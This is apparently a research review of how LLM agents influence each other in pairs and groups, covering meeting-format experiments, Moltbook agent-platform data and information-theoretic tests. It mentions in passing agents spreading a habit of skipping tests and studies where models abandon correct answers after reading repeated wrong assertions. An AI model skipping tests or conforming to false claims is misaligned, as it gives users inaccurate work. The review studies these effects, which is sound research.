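A contact network can replace a full record of meetings if a pairwise rule predicts the agents well when applied meeting by meeting, and if each member's log-odds vary little between meetings. The bound guarantees an averaging error of at most one percentage point when the variance of these log-odds is at most about 0.21, which is a standard deviation of about 0.46.

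Gu and colleagues measured this variance in a simpler design, in which five members met either three times as a full group or once in each of the ten triads. Granite, LFM2.5 and Gemma4 had average variances of 7 to 14, far too large for the bound to rule out a large error. MiniCPM5, Phi4-mini and Qwen3.5 had variances of 0.25 to 0.88, so their error is at most about one to four points.

For those three models, the contact network gives nearly the same predictions as the meeting-by-meeting rule, but that rule explained at most 12% of the effect of larger meetings. None of the six models met both conditions. The contact network never explained more than 9% of the effect of larger meetings, and it could not explain any of the regrouping effect because regrouping keeps every pair's contacts the same.

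A tester may still choose a contact network if the format of meetings changes the outcome by less than the tolerated error. Qwen3.5's outcome typically changed by 2.2 points when larger meetings replaced half of the contacts, which might be acceptable for a rough forecast. It changed by 7.1 points in the simpler design, where all the meetings changed size. The tolerated error therefore has to cover the effect of the largest format change the operator expects.

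### Joint influence or a badly fitted rule

For Phi4-mini and Qwen3.5, no rule explained the effect of larger meetings. The separate experiment with up to six opponents gives some clues about why. The table shows the average shift in a member's log-odds towards the opponents' side when it has no allies present.

| Model | 1 opponent | 2 opponents | 3 opponents | 6 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
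| MiniCPM5-2B | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Phi4-mini | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

MiniCPM5 comes closest to the code author who ignores a lone objection. Two opponents together shift its log-odds by 0.9, while adding their separate effects would predict a shift of about −0.2. A rule that multiplies each peer's separate influence by a weight will struggle to predict this, because each peer has almost no influence alone. Phi4-mini shows a milder version of the same pattern. Joint influence could explain it, but so could the second opponent having a better argument than the first.

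Qwen3.5 does the opposite, as one opponent has nearly as much effect as six. The amount of text may be part of the reason. When Gu and colleagues added three neutral statements beside a single opponent's argument, the opponent's influence on Qwen3.5 fell by 0.68, about half its original value. The extra text probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because six opponents at half strength would still shift the log-odds by about 3.7 if their effects added, and the measured shift was 1.5. The neutral statements had no clear effect on Phi4-mini.

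An agent in a larger meeting also reads more assertions at once. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open-weight models on questions they had first answered correctly. After reading six lines that asserted the same wrong answer without naming a speaker, the models switched to a wrong answer in 66.5% of cases, compared with 19.7% after six neutral lines and 10.3% after a request to double-check. An agent in a meeting of five may therefore be reacting to repetition in its prompt rather than to the number of agents who agree. An operator could reduce that repetition by merging duplicate arguments, without splitting up the meeting.

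*When Order Matters* (2026) cites an experiment in which viewpoints placed later in a debate prompt had more influence on the outcome. None of the four rules has a term for an argument's position in the prompt, so such an effect could also make them fit badly.

The sum rule failed, so separate influences do not simply add on the log-odds scale when meetings grow. The models may be responding to particular combinations of peers or to the length, repetition and order of the text. The test that shows an agent two peers separately and together could help distinguish these explanations, if the tester adds neutral text to keep the length equal and randomizes the order of the arguments. If, across many pairs of peers, one peer's effect on the log-odds still changes when the other is present, at least part of the unexplained effect of larger meetings is probably joint influence. If it does not, the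 unexplained effect more likely comes from how the rules handled longer prompts.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The resize schedule has 26 meetings instead of 40, which can change the averages even if meeting size has no effect. A core member attends 22 meetings in the base schedule and 16 in the resize schedule. In both, ten of these come from the four further triads, so those ten make up a larger share of the total in the resize schedule. If a core member supports the motion with probability 60% in every core meeting, whatever its size, and 50% in the other ten, its average falls by 1.7 points, from 55.5% under the base schedule to 53.8% under the resize schedule.

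This artefact probably works against the shift towards the majority. The further triads include member 6, whose stance is unrelated to the core's majority, so giving them more weight should dilute the majority's influence. The simpler five-member design avoids the problem because it replaces every meeting. In that design, support differed by 7 to 21 points between meetings of five and triads, depending on the model, so the weighting does not fully explain the effect of meeting size.

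Gu and colleagues call the work an exploratory analysis of measurements saved from a larger project. They did not commit to these comparisons in advance, and they picked each model's best rule from several they tried, so the shares explained may be somewhat too high. The main ordering is more reliable because it held in nearly every combination of model and motion, but a new experiment with the rules and outcomes fixed beforehand would be stronger evidence.

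The experiment also records only an immediate response. In *Who Convinced Whom?* by Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), agents had to choose as soon as they had read their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that later changed their answer, this forced choice matched the final answer in 65% of cases for one model, and in 52% and 49% for two others. Recording only the immediate response can therefore miss much of what agents decide after reasoning, which is a reason to check their written answers too.

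### Repeated meetings and larger models

To test whether larger meetings produce lasting consensus, a tester would let each agent carry its new stance and memory into the next meeting. The five-member design is a good starting point, but an agent attends six triads and only three meetings of five, so agents in triads have twice as many chances to change their minds. To correct for this, agents in the meetings of five would also reconsider three times between meetings without seeing any peer messages, so that each agent gives six answers in both arms. Batra and colleagues compared debate with the same number of these solo turns.

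The order of meetings can also affect the outcome. In *Consensus dynamics on temporal hypergraphs*, Neuhäuser, Lambiotte and Schaub (2021) simulated two opposed clusters of ten agents connected by 20 triads. When similar opinions within a triad reinforced each other, the final consensus was closer to the view of the cluster that held the majority in the triads that met first. Under a linear rule, the order did not affect the final consensus. A tester should therefore draw a new random order for each run, because otherwise an effect of the order could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

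Some models change their opinions without any discussion, so a repeated experiment needs a third arm with no peers. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) surveyed ten agents about electric vehicle subsidies over 20 rounds. The opinions began with a standard deviation of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | Spread after 20 rounds of discussion | Spread after 20 rounds without peers |
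|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The last column shows that the claude-opus-5 agents converged just as much alone as they did in discussion. Without it, a tester would conclude that discussion had brought them together. When the researchers gave the agents firmly committed personas, every claude-opus-5 agent stayed on its assigned side without peers, but only 60% did after discussion. Committed personas could therefore give an experiment on meeting formats a steadier baseline.

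*Cycle switching in Steiner triple systems of order 19* (Erskine and Griggs, 2024) recalls a result from 1847 that a population can meet in triads with every pair together exactly once only if its size leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 6. The smallest useful sizes are 7, 9, 13 and 15. With 7 or 9 agents, all such schedules are identical apart from which agent takes which place, so if places are assigned at random, regrouping cannot shift the results in either direction on average. With 15 agents there are 80 different schedules, and 79 of them can be turned into one another by repeated swaps of four triads, like the one between sets A and B. A tester could use these schedules to test whether some ways of arranging triads favour the majority, which the six-member experiment could not show.

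Larger models cost more to test, especially if they return only an answer and no scores. With yes-or-no answers near 50%, a tester needs about 14,000 independent answers per schedule to measure a difference in average support with a standard error of 0.6 points, which is enough to detect a shift of 1.72 points. The rules worth testing may also differ by model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents closely followed a weighted-averaging rule during discussions, while the rule fit Mistral Large agents worst. Weights that fit well in one format may not work after the meetings change, so the tester should estimate them in one schedule and use them to predict the results of another.

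A repeated experiment with AI agents would need to report how often a norm takes over, as well as how many agents hold it on average. Liu and Schaposnik fitted three pairwise models to a simulated group contagion to match the average share of agents infected at the end. On new networks, the pairwise models still came within about two percentage points of that share, at just under 70%. But they produced an outbreak in every run, while the group rule produced one in 86% of runs.

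## Recording groups on a live platform of AI agents

Researchers looking for group effects on a live platform depend on its logs, because nobody arranges the agents' meetings. In an experiment, the researchers arrange them and so know what each agent read and which other agents were present. Most of the evidence from live platforms so far comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that opened in January 2026, where AI agents post and comment and people watch. Its public data contain millions of posts and comments but do not show who read them.

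Suppose 100 agents read a thread in which two others describe a habit of skipping tests. Ten take up the habit and say so in a comment, while the other 90 neither adopt it nor comment. The public record shows only the ten who commented, so the adoption rate appears to be 100% when it was actually 10%. Without a record of silent readers, nobody can recover a response curve from such data.

### What to log

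| Log entry | Why a later test needs it |
|---|---|
| Every agent that opened the thread, including those that did nothing | Adoption rates must count agents that saw the behaviour and did not copy it |
| The messages in the agent's prompt at each decision, in order | Members of one thread may have read different messages |
| The time of each reading, decision and message | An agent cannot respond to a message that arrived after it decided |
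| The thread, the message replied to, and the feed or notification that led the agent there | Analysts can regroup the events later, and can separate the platform's choices from the agents' |
| Model, operator, instructions and memory, with version numbers | Agents with the same model or operator may act alike without influencing each other |

Outside researchers can reconstruct only part of what agents saw. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) approximated it by saving Moltbook's feeds 31 times, about 10.5 hours apart. The average burst of joint activity on a post lasted about four minutes, so a post could rise and fall in the feed between two snapshots. The gaps between snapshots matter because agents mostly meet through the feed. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents began with a new post rather than a mention or a direct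 message.

Records of the largest groups are the least complete. When Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected Moltbook data for *Let There Be Claws*, the platform's interface returned at most 100 comments per post, omitted replies to comments, and gave vote totals without the voters' names.

Instruction files need logging because the whole population may follow them. Many Moltbook agents fetch a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes and carry it out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) identifies six changes to these instructions in 40 days, based on archived copies. New rate limits changed behaviour at once, while advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. Without the version history, an analyst could mistake a sudden change in behaviour caused by new instructions for a tipping point.

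### The window decides who forms a group

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to study groups on Moltbook in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. They divide time into 60-minute windows and treat each thread within a window as a hyperedge containing the post's author and every agent that commented during that hour.

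Suppose an agent posts at 10:05, and A comments at 10:10, B at 10:40 and C at 11:10. One-hour windows starting on the hour give the groups {author, A, B} and {author, C}. Half-hour windows give three pairs, and a two-hour window gives one group of four. None of these groupings matches what the agents could have read. C may have seen both earlier comments, but A commented before B or C did.

Lu and colleagues tried windows from 15 minutes to two hours, and their summary measures changed by less than 5%. This is plausible because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about half of all first comments arrive within a minute. But this stability does not show that the members of a group read each other's comments. In the discussions that Lu and colleagues ran themselves, an agent's prompt contained only the six most recent relevant comments, so an agent could belong to a thread without seeing all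 of it.

Other definitions produce very different groups. Price and colleagues linked any two agents that had posted in the same community. This gave 10,191 agents about 32 million links, or about 62% of all possible pairs, largely because so many agents post in one general community. When they left out communities with more than 100 members, only 804 agents remained. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for several agents acting on the same post within minutes. They found 7,485 episodes when they required three agents within five minutes, and 2,058 with seven agents within ten minutes. An operator should therefore store the individual events and let the analyst define the groups.

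### An equality score for groups

Lu and colleagues argue that Moltbook's threads look like group discussions but work more like broadcasts, in which a few very active agents address spectators. Their record covers 174,458 active agents, although the hypergraph in their main comparison has 23,840 agents and 49,519 groups. They score each group of three or more by how equal its members are:

score = 1 − Σ |*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ| / (2 × number of pairs × mean *d*)

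Here *d*ᵢ is the number of groups that agent *i* belongs to across the platform, and the sum runs over all pairs in the group. If one member of a three-agent group belongs to ten groups and the other two belong only to this one, the pairwise differences are 9, 9 and 0 and the mean number of groups per member is 4, so the score is 1 − 18/24 = 0.25. If all three belong to ten groups, the score is 1.

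The average score was 0.41 on Moltbook and 0.69 among 403 conference attendees who wore proximity sensors. Lu and colleagues link this gap to earlier research in which human groups performed better when members took more equal turns in conversation. But the score doesn't measure turns. The three agents who score 0.25 may each have written five comments, and three equally active agents score 1 even if one wrote nearly everything in the thread.

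The conference is also an odd benchmark because its groups average 68 people, who cannot all have stood within 1.5 metres of each other, so the groups are probably not single conversations. Reddit's threads are more comparable to Moltbook's. Their score is 0.52, so the gap between Moltbook and Reddit is less than half the gap between Moltbook and the conference.

Another headline figure, that 93.5% of Moltbook posts received no replies, is probably about comments rather than posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reported that in the platform's first days, 93.5% of comments had no replies and 94.6% of posts had at least one comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a longer period and found that 59.6% of posts had no comments.

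### The randomised comparison

To see whether chance could produce the same structure, Lu and colleagues shuffled agents among groups 1,000 times, keeping the size of every group and the number of groups each agent belonged to. They then measured how many standard deviations the real network was from the average shuffle (the z-score). In the real network, the contacts of agents who had met overlapped far more than in the shuffles (*z* = 170.7), but sets of three linked agents were less likely to have met as a group of three (*z* = −22.2).

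The paper also reports z-scores of 129.6 for inequality in the number of groups per agent and 134.9 for mean group size. These cannot come from the procedure it describes, which holds both quantities fixed, so every shuffle would have the same values as the real data.

The four z-scores leave out the equality score, for which a comparison would be most useful. If a few agents join hundreds of threads and most join one or two, random mixing will often put very active agents in the same threads as occasional ones. A low equality score could therefore result from unequal activity alone, even if hubs have no further tendency to dominate discussions.

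### Coordinated accounts

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis without accounts that looked coordinated. They flagged agents that met any of four criteria:

- more than 847 posts in three months
- at least three consecutive posts less than a second apart
- near-duplicate text
- membership of a cluster of more than ten agents posting to one thread within five seconds

These criteria flagged 66.1% of active agents. Most of the flagged agents met the second or third criterion, which an automated account acting alone can also meet. The last criterion, the most direct sign of coordination, flagged 27 agents.

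Removing the flagged accounts lowered mean group size from 9.93 to 5.54, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a worse collapse. But activity also became more equal. The Gini coefficient of group membership, which is 0 when all agents belong to equally many groups and near 1 when a few account for almost everything, fell from 0.863 to 0.781. Their check on the flagging threshold starts from different baselines, with a mean size of 5.21 and a Gini coefficient of 0.926 before any removal. Since 5.21 is already below the 5.54 that remained after removal in the main analysis, it is hard to tell how much the flagged accounts mattered. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts may have damaged real groups or supplied most of the groups.

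A few accounts can distort the record. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments over two weeks. *Mind Viruses* (2026) similarly reports that removing posts about a single crypto token cut a Moltbook dataset from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. Several messages that seemed to be spreading from agent to agent came mostly from one agent or a few.

### From the score to a tipping point

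Lu and colleagues then put their measurements into an adapted version of Iacopini and colleagues' triad model. They multiply the strength of group influence by the equality score, so the model assumes that raising the score from 0.41 to 0.69 strengthens group influence by about two thirds. With their fitted values, the model allows two stable outcomes for the conference but not for Moltbook. When they varied three uncertain parameters, only 31% of 500 combinations gave that result.

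They also estimate that a norm on Moltbook would need a critical mass of more than 30%, and contrast this with a reply rate of 6.5%. The two numbers are not comparable, because the first is a share of agents that have adopted a norm and the second is a share of messages that got a reply.

### The 1,040 simulations

Lu and colleagues tested whether group structure causes sudden transitions by simulating 100 agents for 500 rounds in four formats: random pairs, pairs in which both agents had to be willing to interact, triads, and groups of five. They ran each format 20 times at each of 13 starting shares of adopters, for a total of 1,040 runs.

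With 5% initial adopters, the norm reached about 91% of agents through either kind of pair, but ended at 1.6% in triads and 0.3% in groups of five. With 15% initial adopters, it reached 97% in triads. At 10%, triad runs ended near either 1% or 96%, and none ended between 30% and 70%.

These results do not isolate the effect of meeting in triads, because the adoption rule changed too. In pairs, each adopter had a 5% chance of persuading its partner. In triads, two adopters always persuaded the third agent and a lone adopter never did. Requiring two adopters can create a critical mass even when an agent meets them separately. Contacts per agent also rose, from about three per round in pairs to about eight in triads.

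A fairer design would vary meeting size and the adoption rule separately. In one new condition, agents would meet in triads, but each adopter would independently have the same 5% chance of persuading another agent. In another, agents would meet in pairs and adopt after meeting two adopters in the same round. If contacts were also matched, any remaining difference between pairs and triads under the same rule would come from meeting size.

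The published rule also fails to reproduce the published outcome. It lets agents adopt the norm but never abandon it, so the share of adopters cannot fall below its starting 5%, yet it ended at 1.6% in triads and 0.3% in groups of five. Adding the same rate of abandonment to every format would not explain these declines. If agents mix evenly, a loss of about 1.4% of adopters per round would hold the pairs at 91%. But at that rate, a population in triads that starts with five adopters would gain about 0.8 adopters in the first round and lose only 0.07, so the norm should grow. The triads must have lost adopters through some further rule.

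The simulations do not test the broadcast pattern that Lu and colleagues describe on Moltbook, because none of the four formats has a hub. They do suggest that a rare norm spreads more easily through pairs than through triads. If so, a platform where pairwise contact has replaced group discussion could still form new norms and would not be protected from them.

### Runs with 22 language models

Lu and colleagues also ran discussions among agents built on 22 language models, mostly with 8 to 24 agents at a time. The agents talked in pairs, triads, groups of five, or a star in which one hub agent joined every thread. They discussed a proposed norm of always stating their confidence and numbering their points. An agent counted as an adopter if it rated its support above 50 out of 100 after eight rounds.

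Within each set of runs, the equality score for a given format was almost identical across models. Lu and colleagues conclude that collective behaviour is limited by how agents are connected, not by the model. But the experimenters decide who joins which thread, and that alone determines the score, so we can calculate it without running a model. In a star of 100 agents, the hub joins 25 threads per round and every other agent joins one. One minus the ordinary Gini coefficient within each thread averages 0.339, which is the score they report. Their published formula has a slightly different divisor and would give 0.171, so it is unclear which version produced the 0.41 for Moltbook and the 0.69 for the conference.

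The paper reports a score of exactly 0.000 for pairs in every model. The formula applies only to groups of three or more, so these identical scores are a convention. For a set of Enron emails that contained only pairs, the paper instead lists the score as not applicable.

Under identical conditions, adoption of the norm ranged from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4, so structure did not determine the outcome. Comparing adoption in the star with adoption in groups of five for the same model could show the effect of a hub, since both formats put five agents in a thread. Lu and colleagues report a significance test for these runs, but it compares equality scores, not adoption.

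### Platform effects and agent effects

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the platform's effect from the agents' effect, because their human datasets differ from Moltbook in both respects. The same problem affects *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit and finds more one-way, broadcast-like exchanges on Moltbook.

Some of the pattern probably comes from the instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the many comments and few votes to the checklist, which told agents to consider commenting but for a long time had no step for voting. The people who run the agents matter too. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of 181,585 Moltbook agents over nearly five months, found that the agents whose writing was least like human discussion tended to have users who treated the platform as a new world to explore.

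Lu and colleagues found similar equality scores for agents with and without a verified X account, and took this as evidence that human involvement makes no difference. But owners verify their agents through X when registering them, so a verified account does not show that a person steers the agent's posts. Observing the same agents on a second platform with a different feed would be a better test.

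### Do the same agents keep meeting?

Group effects can build up only if agents meet again, and on Moltbook few agents even reply to each other. Holtz found that 19.7% of reply links in the first 3.5 days had a link in the other direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% over 40 days. Price and colleagues found about 1%, but their data lacked replies to comments, which excluded many possible reciprocal links.

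Some pairs do persist. In *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026) studied 4,434 busy threads from an 11-day period. The odds of a repeated mutual exchange between the original poster and a commenter were about 2.2 times as high in threads where commenters asked the poster to reply as in threads where they didn't. This association appeared when a language model identified the requests in context, but not when a simple keyword search was used. The study cannot show that asking for a reply caused the exchanges.

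Moltbook's reply network also contains many triangles, more than nearly all the human networks in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). This need not contradict the low closure that Lu and colleagues report, because three agents form a triangle when each pair exchanges replies in a separate thread, even if the three never interact as a group.

A controlled population gives better evidence on recurring ties because researchers can restart it. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same world of 50 agents ten times. The agents had memories and fixed personas but no assigned goals, and chose whether to use a public feed, private messages or group workspaces. The researchers logged reading as well as writing. Two agents counted as in contact during an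 hour if, for example, one messaged, mentioned or read the other, and they counted as a sustained pair after seven consecutive hours of contact.

In all ten worlds, agents interacted widely at first, then settled into a small number of sustained pairs, about 81 of the 1,225 possible. Across the worlds, 23 pairs were each sustained in at least four, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had kept its number of partners but chosen them at random. A few sociable agents therefore cannot explain the difference. Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last.

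The result may not hold for other agents. When Llama 4 Scout replaced the original Qwen model, 11 pairs recurred in at least three of ten worlds, fewer than the 21 expected by chance. Three other sets of personas also showed no excess, but each was run in only five worlds, so a real effect could easily have been missed. Agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash kept in touch with an average of 39 of their 49 possible partners, which made it hard for particular pairs to stand out.

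Alisch and colleagues tested only pairs, even though their agents had group workspaces. Fifty agents can form 19,600 triads. The next step is to test whether some triads recur across worlds more often than their recurring pairs would predict. This would require a log of which agents had read the same workspace messages before each agent acted.

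## Testing records of behaviour against pairwise models

Suppose two reviewers each decide by a coin flip whether to object to a piece of code, and the author withdraws the code when exactly one of them objects. A tester who searches a log of these reviews for related pairs of agents will find none, however long the log is. The reviewers agree half the time, and the author withdraws the code half the time whether or not a particular reviewer objects. Yet what any two of the agents did determines what the third did. This is called the parity example because the author's response depends on whether the number of objections is odd or even.

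### Synergy and redundancy

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *z*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *z*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*z*))]

Let *X* and *Y* be the reviewers' decisions and *Z* the author's. Each of the four combinations of *X* and *Z* has probability 1/4, which equals the product of the separate probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2. Every logarithm in the mutual information formula is therefore log₂ 1 = 0, so the mutual information of *X* and *Z* is zero bits. The same is true of the other two pairs.

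The two reviewers can also be treated as one variable with four values. Each value has probability 1/4 and determines the response, and each response has probability 1/2 overall. The ratio is (1/4) / (1/4 × 1/2) = 2, so every logarithm is 1 and *I*(*X*, *Y*; *Z*) is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

This bit is *synergy*, information that several variables carry jointly and none of them carries alone. *Redundancy* is information that each of several variables carries by itself. If both reviewers follow the same checklist and the author obeys them, each reviewer carries one bit about the author, and the two together still carry only one. In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed *partial information decomposition*, which splits the total into four parts:

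*I*(*X*, *Y*; *Z*) = redundancy + unique to *X* + unique to *Y* + synergy

Subtracting *I*(*X*; *Z*) and *I*(*Y*; *Z*) from the total leaves synergy minus redundancy, which is +1 in the parity example and −1 in the checklist example. A researcher has to choose a definition of redundancy to separate it from synergy, and the available definitions can disagree.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that a system's collective behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information. This gives the vague term "emergence" a measurable meaning, but synergy is a pattern in behaviour that pairwise influence can also produce.

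### Joint patterns without joint influence

Suppose the author never withdraws the code if neither reviewer objects, withdraws it half the time if one does, and always withdraws it if both do. Each objection adds 50 percentage points, so there is no group effect on the probability scale. But if each reviewer objects half the time, independently of the other, each reviewer's response provides 0.19 bits of information about the author's decision, and the two together provide 0.50, which is 0.12 more than the sum. Knowing whether one reviewer objected tells us more about the decision when we also know whether the other did.

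*Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) gives a general condition for synergy among three variables that follow a joint bell curve. They are synergistic if two of them correlate with the third but are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with each other. Any agent that listens separately to two independent colleagues could meet this condition.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, distinguish the rules that generate data from the patterns in the data. Their example has three units that each tend to differ from the other two. Each unit has only two options, so at least two units must match. In the extreme case, all three never match, and the other six joint states are equally likely. The total dependence among the units (the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy) is then 3 −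 log₂ 6, or about 0.41 bits. This is more than the three pairs share (about 0.08 bits each, or 0.25 in total), even though the units influence each other only in pairs.

Pérez-Reche describes a stricter test, which builds the most random distribution that matches the statistics of every pair and checks whether it reproduces the whole record. For the three contrary units it does, because their pair statistics already rule out unanimity. In the parity example, every pair looks like two independent coin flips, so the most random distribution gives all eight joint states equal probability. Only four of those states ever occur, so this distribution has one bit more entropy than the record.

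A record that fails this test may still come from agents that never influenced each other. Suppose three agents with the same training each answer questions alone. On 10% of the questions, a misleading phrase gives each agent an 80% chance of erring. On the rest, each agent has a 1% chance of erring.

| How many of the other two erred | Chance that the third erred | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | −4.3 |
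| One | 52% | 0.1 |
| Both | 80% | 1.4 |

An analyst who did not know about the phrase might conclude that errors spread from agent to agent. The first error appears to raise the log-odds by 4.4 and the second by only 1.3, so a model with a group term would fit better than one in which each error adds the same amount. Pérez-Reche concludes that observation cannot identify the mechanism without further assumptions, sufficiently detailed timing or interventions.

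The same caution applies to formal tests of dependence. Liu, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions*, use a measure that is zero whenever one of three variables is independent of the other two:

*P*₁₂₃ − *P*₁*P*₂₃ − *P*₂*P*₁₃ − *P*₃*P*₁₂ + 2*P*₁*P*₂*P*₃

In the parity example, the measure is 1/8 for each joint state that occurs and −1/8 for each that does not. To test for a three-way dependence, the researchers shuffle each variable in turn while keeping the other two together, and report a dependence only if the record differs from all three sets of shuffles. This prevents two related agents and an unrelated third agent from counting as a group. The test does not exclude shared causes, and the measure is nonzero for the three agents with the misleading phrase. With four agents, the test must also exclude two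 separate conversations between pairs, and Liu and colleagues use a more general measure for this.

### Signatures of group rules

Some patterns may still be more common under group rules than under pairwise ones. Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, looked for one in simulations of the triad model of contagion, with 200 agents that each had about 20 contacts and six triads. For each member of a trio, they compared what the other two revealed about its next state:

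score = *I*(next; *A*) + *I*(next; *B*) − *I*(next; *A* and *B* together)

All three terms take the member's own current state as known. Robiglio and colleagues added the three members' scores, and a negative total means that synergy outweighs redundancy. As group influence grew stronger, totals became more negative in true triads than in triangles, where three agents have only pairwise links. A measure based on pairs alone, summed over the trio, could not distinguish triads from triangles. The group score separated them well only under some conditions, and there was little difference when group influence was too weak to produce a tipping point or when the behaviour died out.

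The comparison did not hold total influence constant. Members of a triad have the same pairwise links as members of a triangle, plus the group influence, so they affect each other more overall. The paper's other model shows why this matters. It gives each agent a state of +1 or −1 and adds a term that equals 1 when all three members of a triad match and 0 otherwise. For three such agents, that term is

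(1 + *s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₁*s*₃ + *s*₂*s*₃) / 4

This contains only products of pairs, so the supposed group interaction just strengthens the three pairwise ties. But the score picked out the triads in this model too. A tester who finds strong synergy in a trio of AI agents should therefore compare that trio with others whose pairwise ties are equally strong.

### Ten agents guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied information measures to AI agents. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not see each other's guesses or know how many agents were playing. If all ten react identically, the total swings back and forth, so they do better if some adjust more than others.

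Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained the game, the persona prompt also gave each agent a character, and the third prompt added an instruction to think about what others might guess. The analysis had six steps:

1. Subtract an equal share of the hidden number from each guess. If the number is 200, a guess of 26 becomes +6.
2. Sort the results into two bins, high and low.
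3. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, calculate how much their current states reveal about their joint next state, and extract the synergy. The group's score is the median over pairs.
4. Calculate how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and subtract what each agent's state predicts separately.
5. For each of the 120 trios, calculate *G*₃, the information that the three agents carry about the next group error minus the information carried by the best pair among them.
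6. Repeat the calculations on shuffled records and compare.

One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroyed any lasting roles. Another reordered blocks of rounds, which destroyed longer sequences of reactions.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information that trios carry about the next group error | About zero | About zero | Clearly positive |
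| Extra information from a trio over its best pair (*G*₃) | Slightly positive | About zero | About zero |

Agents told to think about others became more predictable as a group, but trios predicted the group's error no better than their best pair. Riedl attributes the group's stability to pairwise alignment rather than to anything that needs three agents. The paper's evidence that a prompt can turn separate agents into a collective therefore doesn't show that the collective needs interactions beyond pairs. Among the other models, combined tests found a positive *G*₃ in Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, but not in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

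The evidence for synergy depends on how the data are analysed. In the test of the whole group's error, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, although a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. When Riedl removed linear trends and used three bins instead of two, pair synergy was significant under the plain and persona prompts but not under the third. When Riedl compared the agents with simulated players that each searched for the number independently, only agents given the third prompt passed the test.

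The Williams–Beer definition of redundancy causes a further problem. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each nearly always repeats its last choice, high or low, but occasionally switches at random. Over a long record, each agent's current state carries nearly one bit about their joint next state, and the two together carry nearly two. The definition compares the amounts of information but not their content, so it treats these two different bits as one shared bit and counts the remaining bit, or nearly all of it, as synergy. Rearranging the rounds does not correct this, because it also breaks up each agent's own habits. Riedl's pair-synergy test can therefore give a positive result without any interaction, although it isn't clear how much this affected the guessing-game results.

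The game also gives all ten agents the same feedback, such as "too high", which depends on the sum of their guesses. An analyst who omits this feedback from the model could mistake the game's rule for a joint response by the agents. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

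### Ten thousand communities and one pairwise equation

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of agents' behaviour a pairwise equation could describe. The researchers ran more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents, for eight rounds. The agents either answered two-option mathematics problems or said whether they agreed with political statements. In each round, an agent read short messages from its contacts, grouped by whether it tended to agree or disagree with the sender, and then answered again.

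The equation borrows from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring magnets align. If *s*ⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on agent *j*'s current answer, then

log-odds that agent *i* answers +1 = *g*ᵢ + *A* Σ *s*ⱼ (friendly contacts) + *B* Σ *s*ⱼ (unfriendly contacts)

Here *g*ᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question, estimated from its persona and the wording. El and colleagues write the equation with three strengths instead of two, but the predictions are the same. Every contact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and no term contains two contacts, so the model is pairwise on the log-odds scale. The fitted *A* ranged from 0.99 to 3.03. At the lower value, an agent with no leaning and three friendly contacts, two in favour and one against, answers +1 with a probability of 73%.

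The researchers fitted the equation to half of the questions and tested it on the rest. Agents seldom changed their answers, so the researchers gave equal weight to switches and non-switches in each direction. With this weighting, a rule that always predicts that an agent will keep its current answer scores 50%.

| Rule for predicting the next answer | Random networks, four models | New kinds of network, GPT-4o-mini |
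|---|---|---|
| Copy the current answer | 50% | 50% |
| Use only the persona and the question | 45–61% | 43–50% |
| Follow the average of the whole community | 54–74% | 51–73% |
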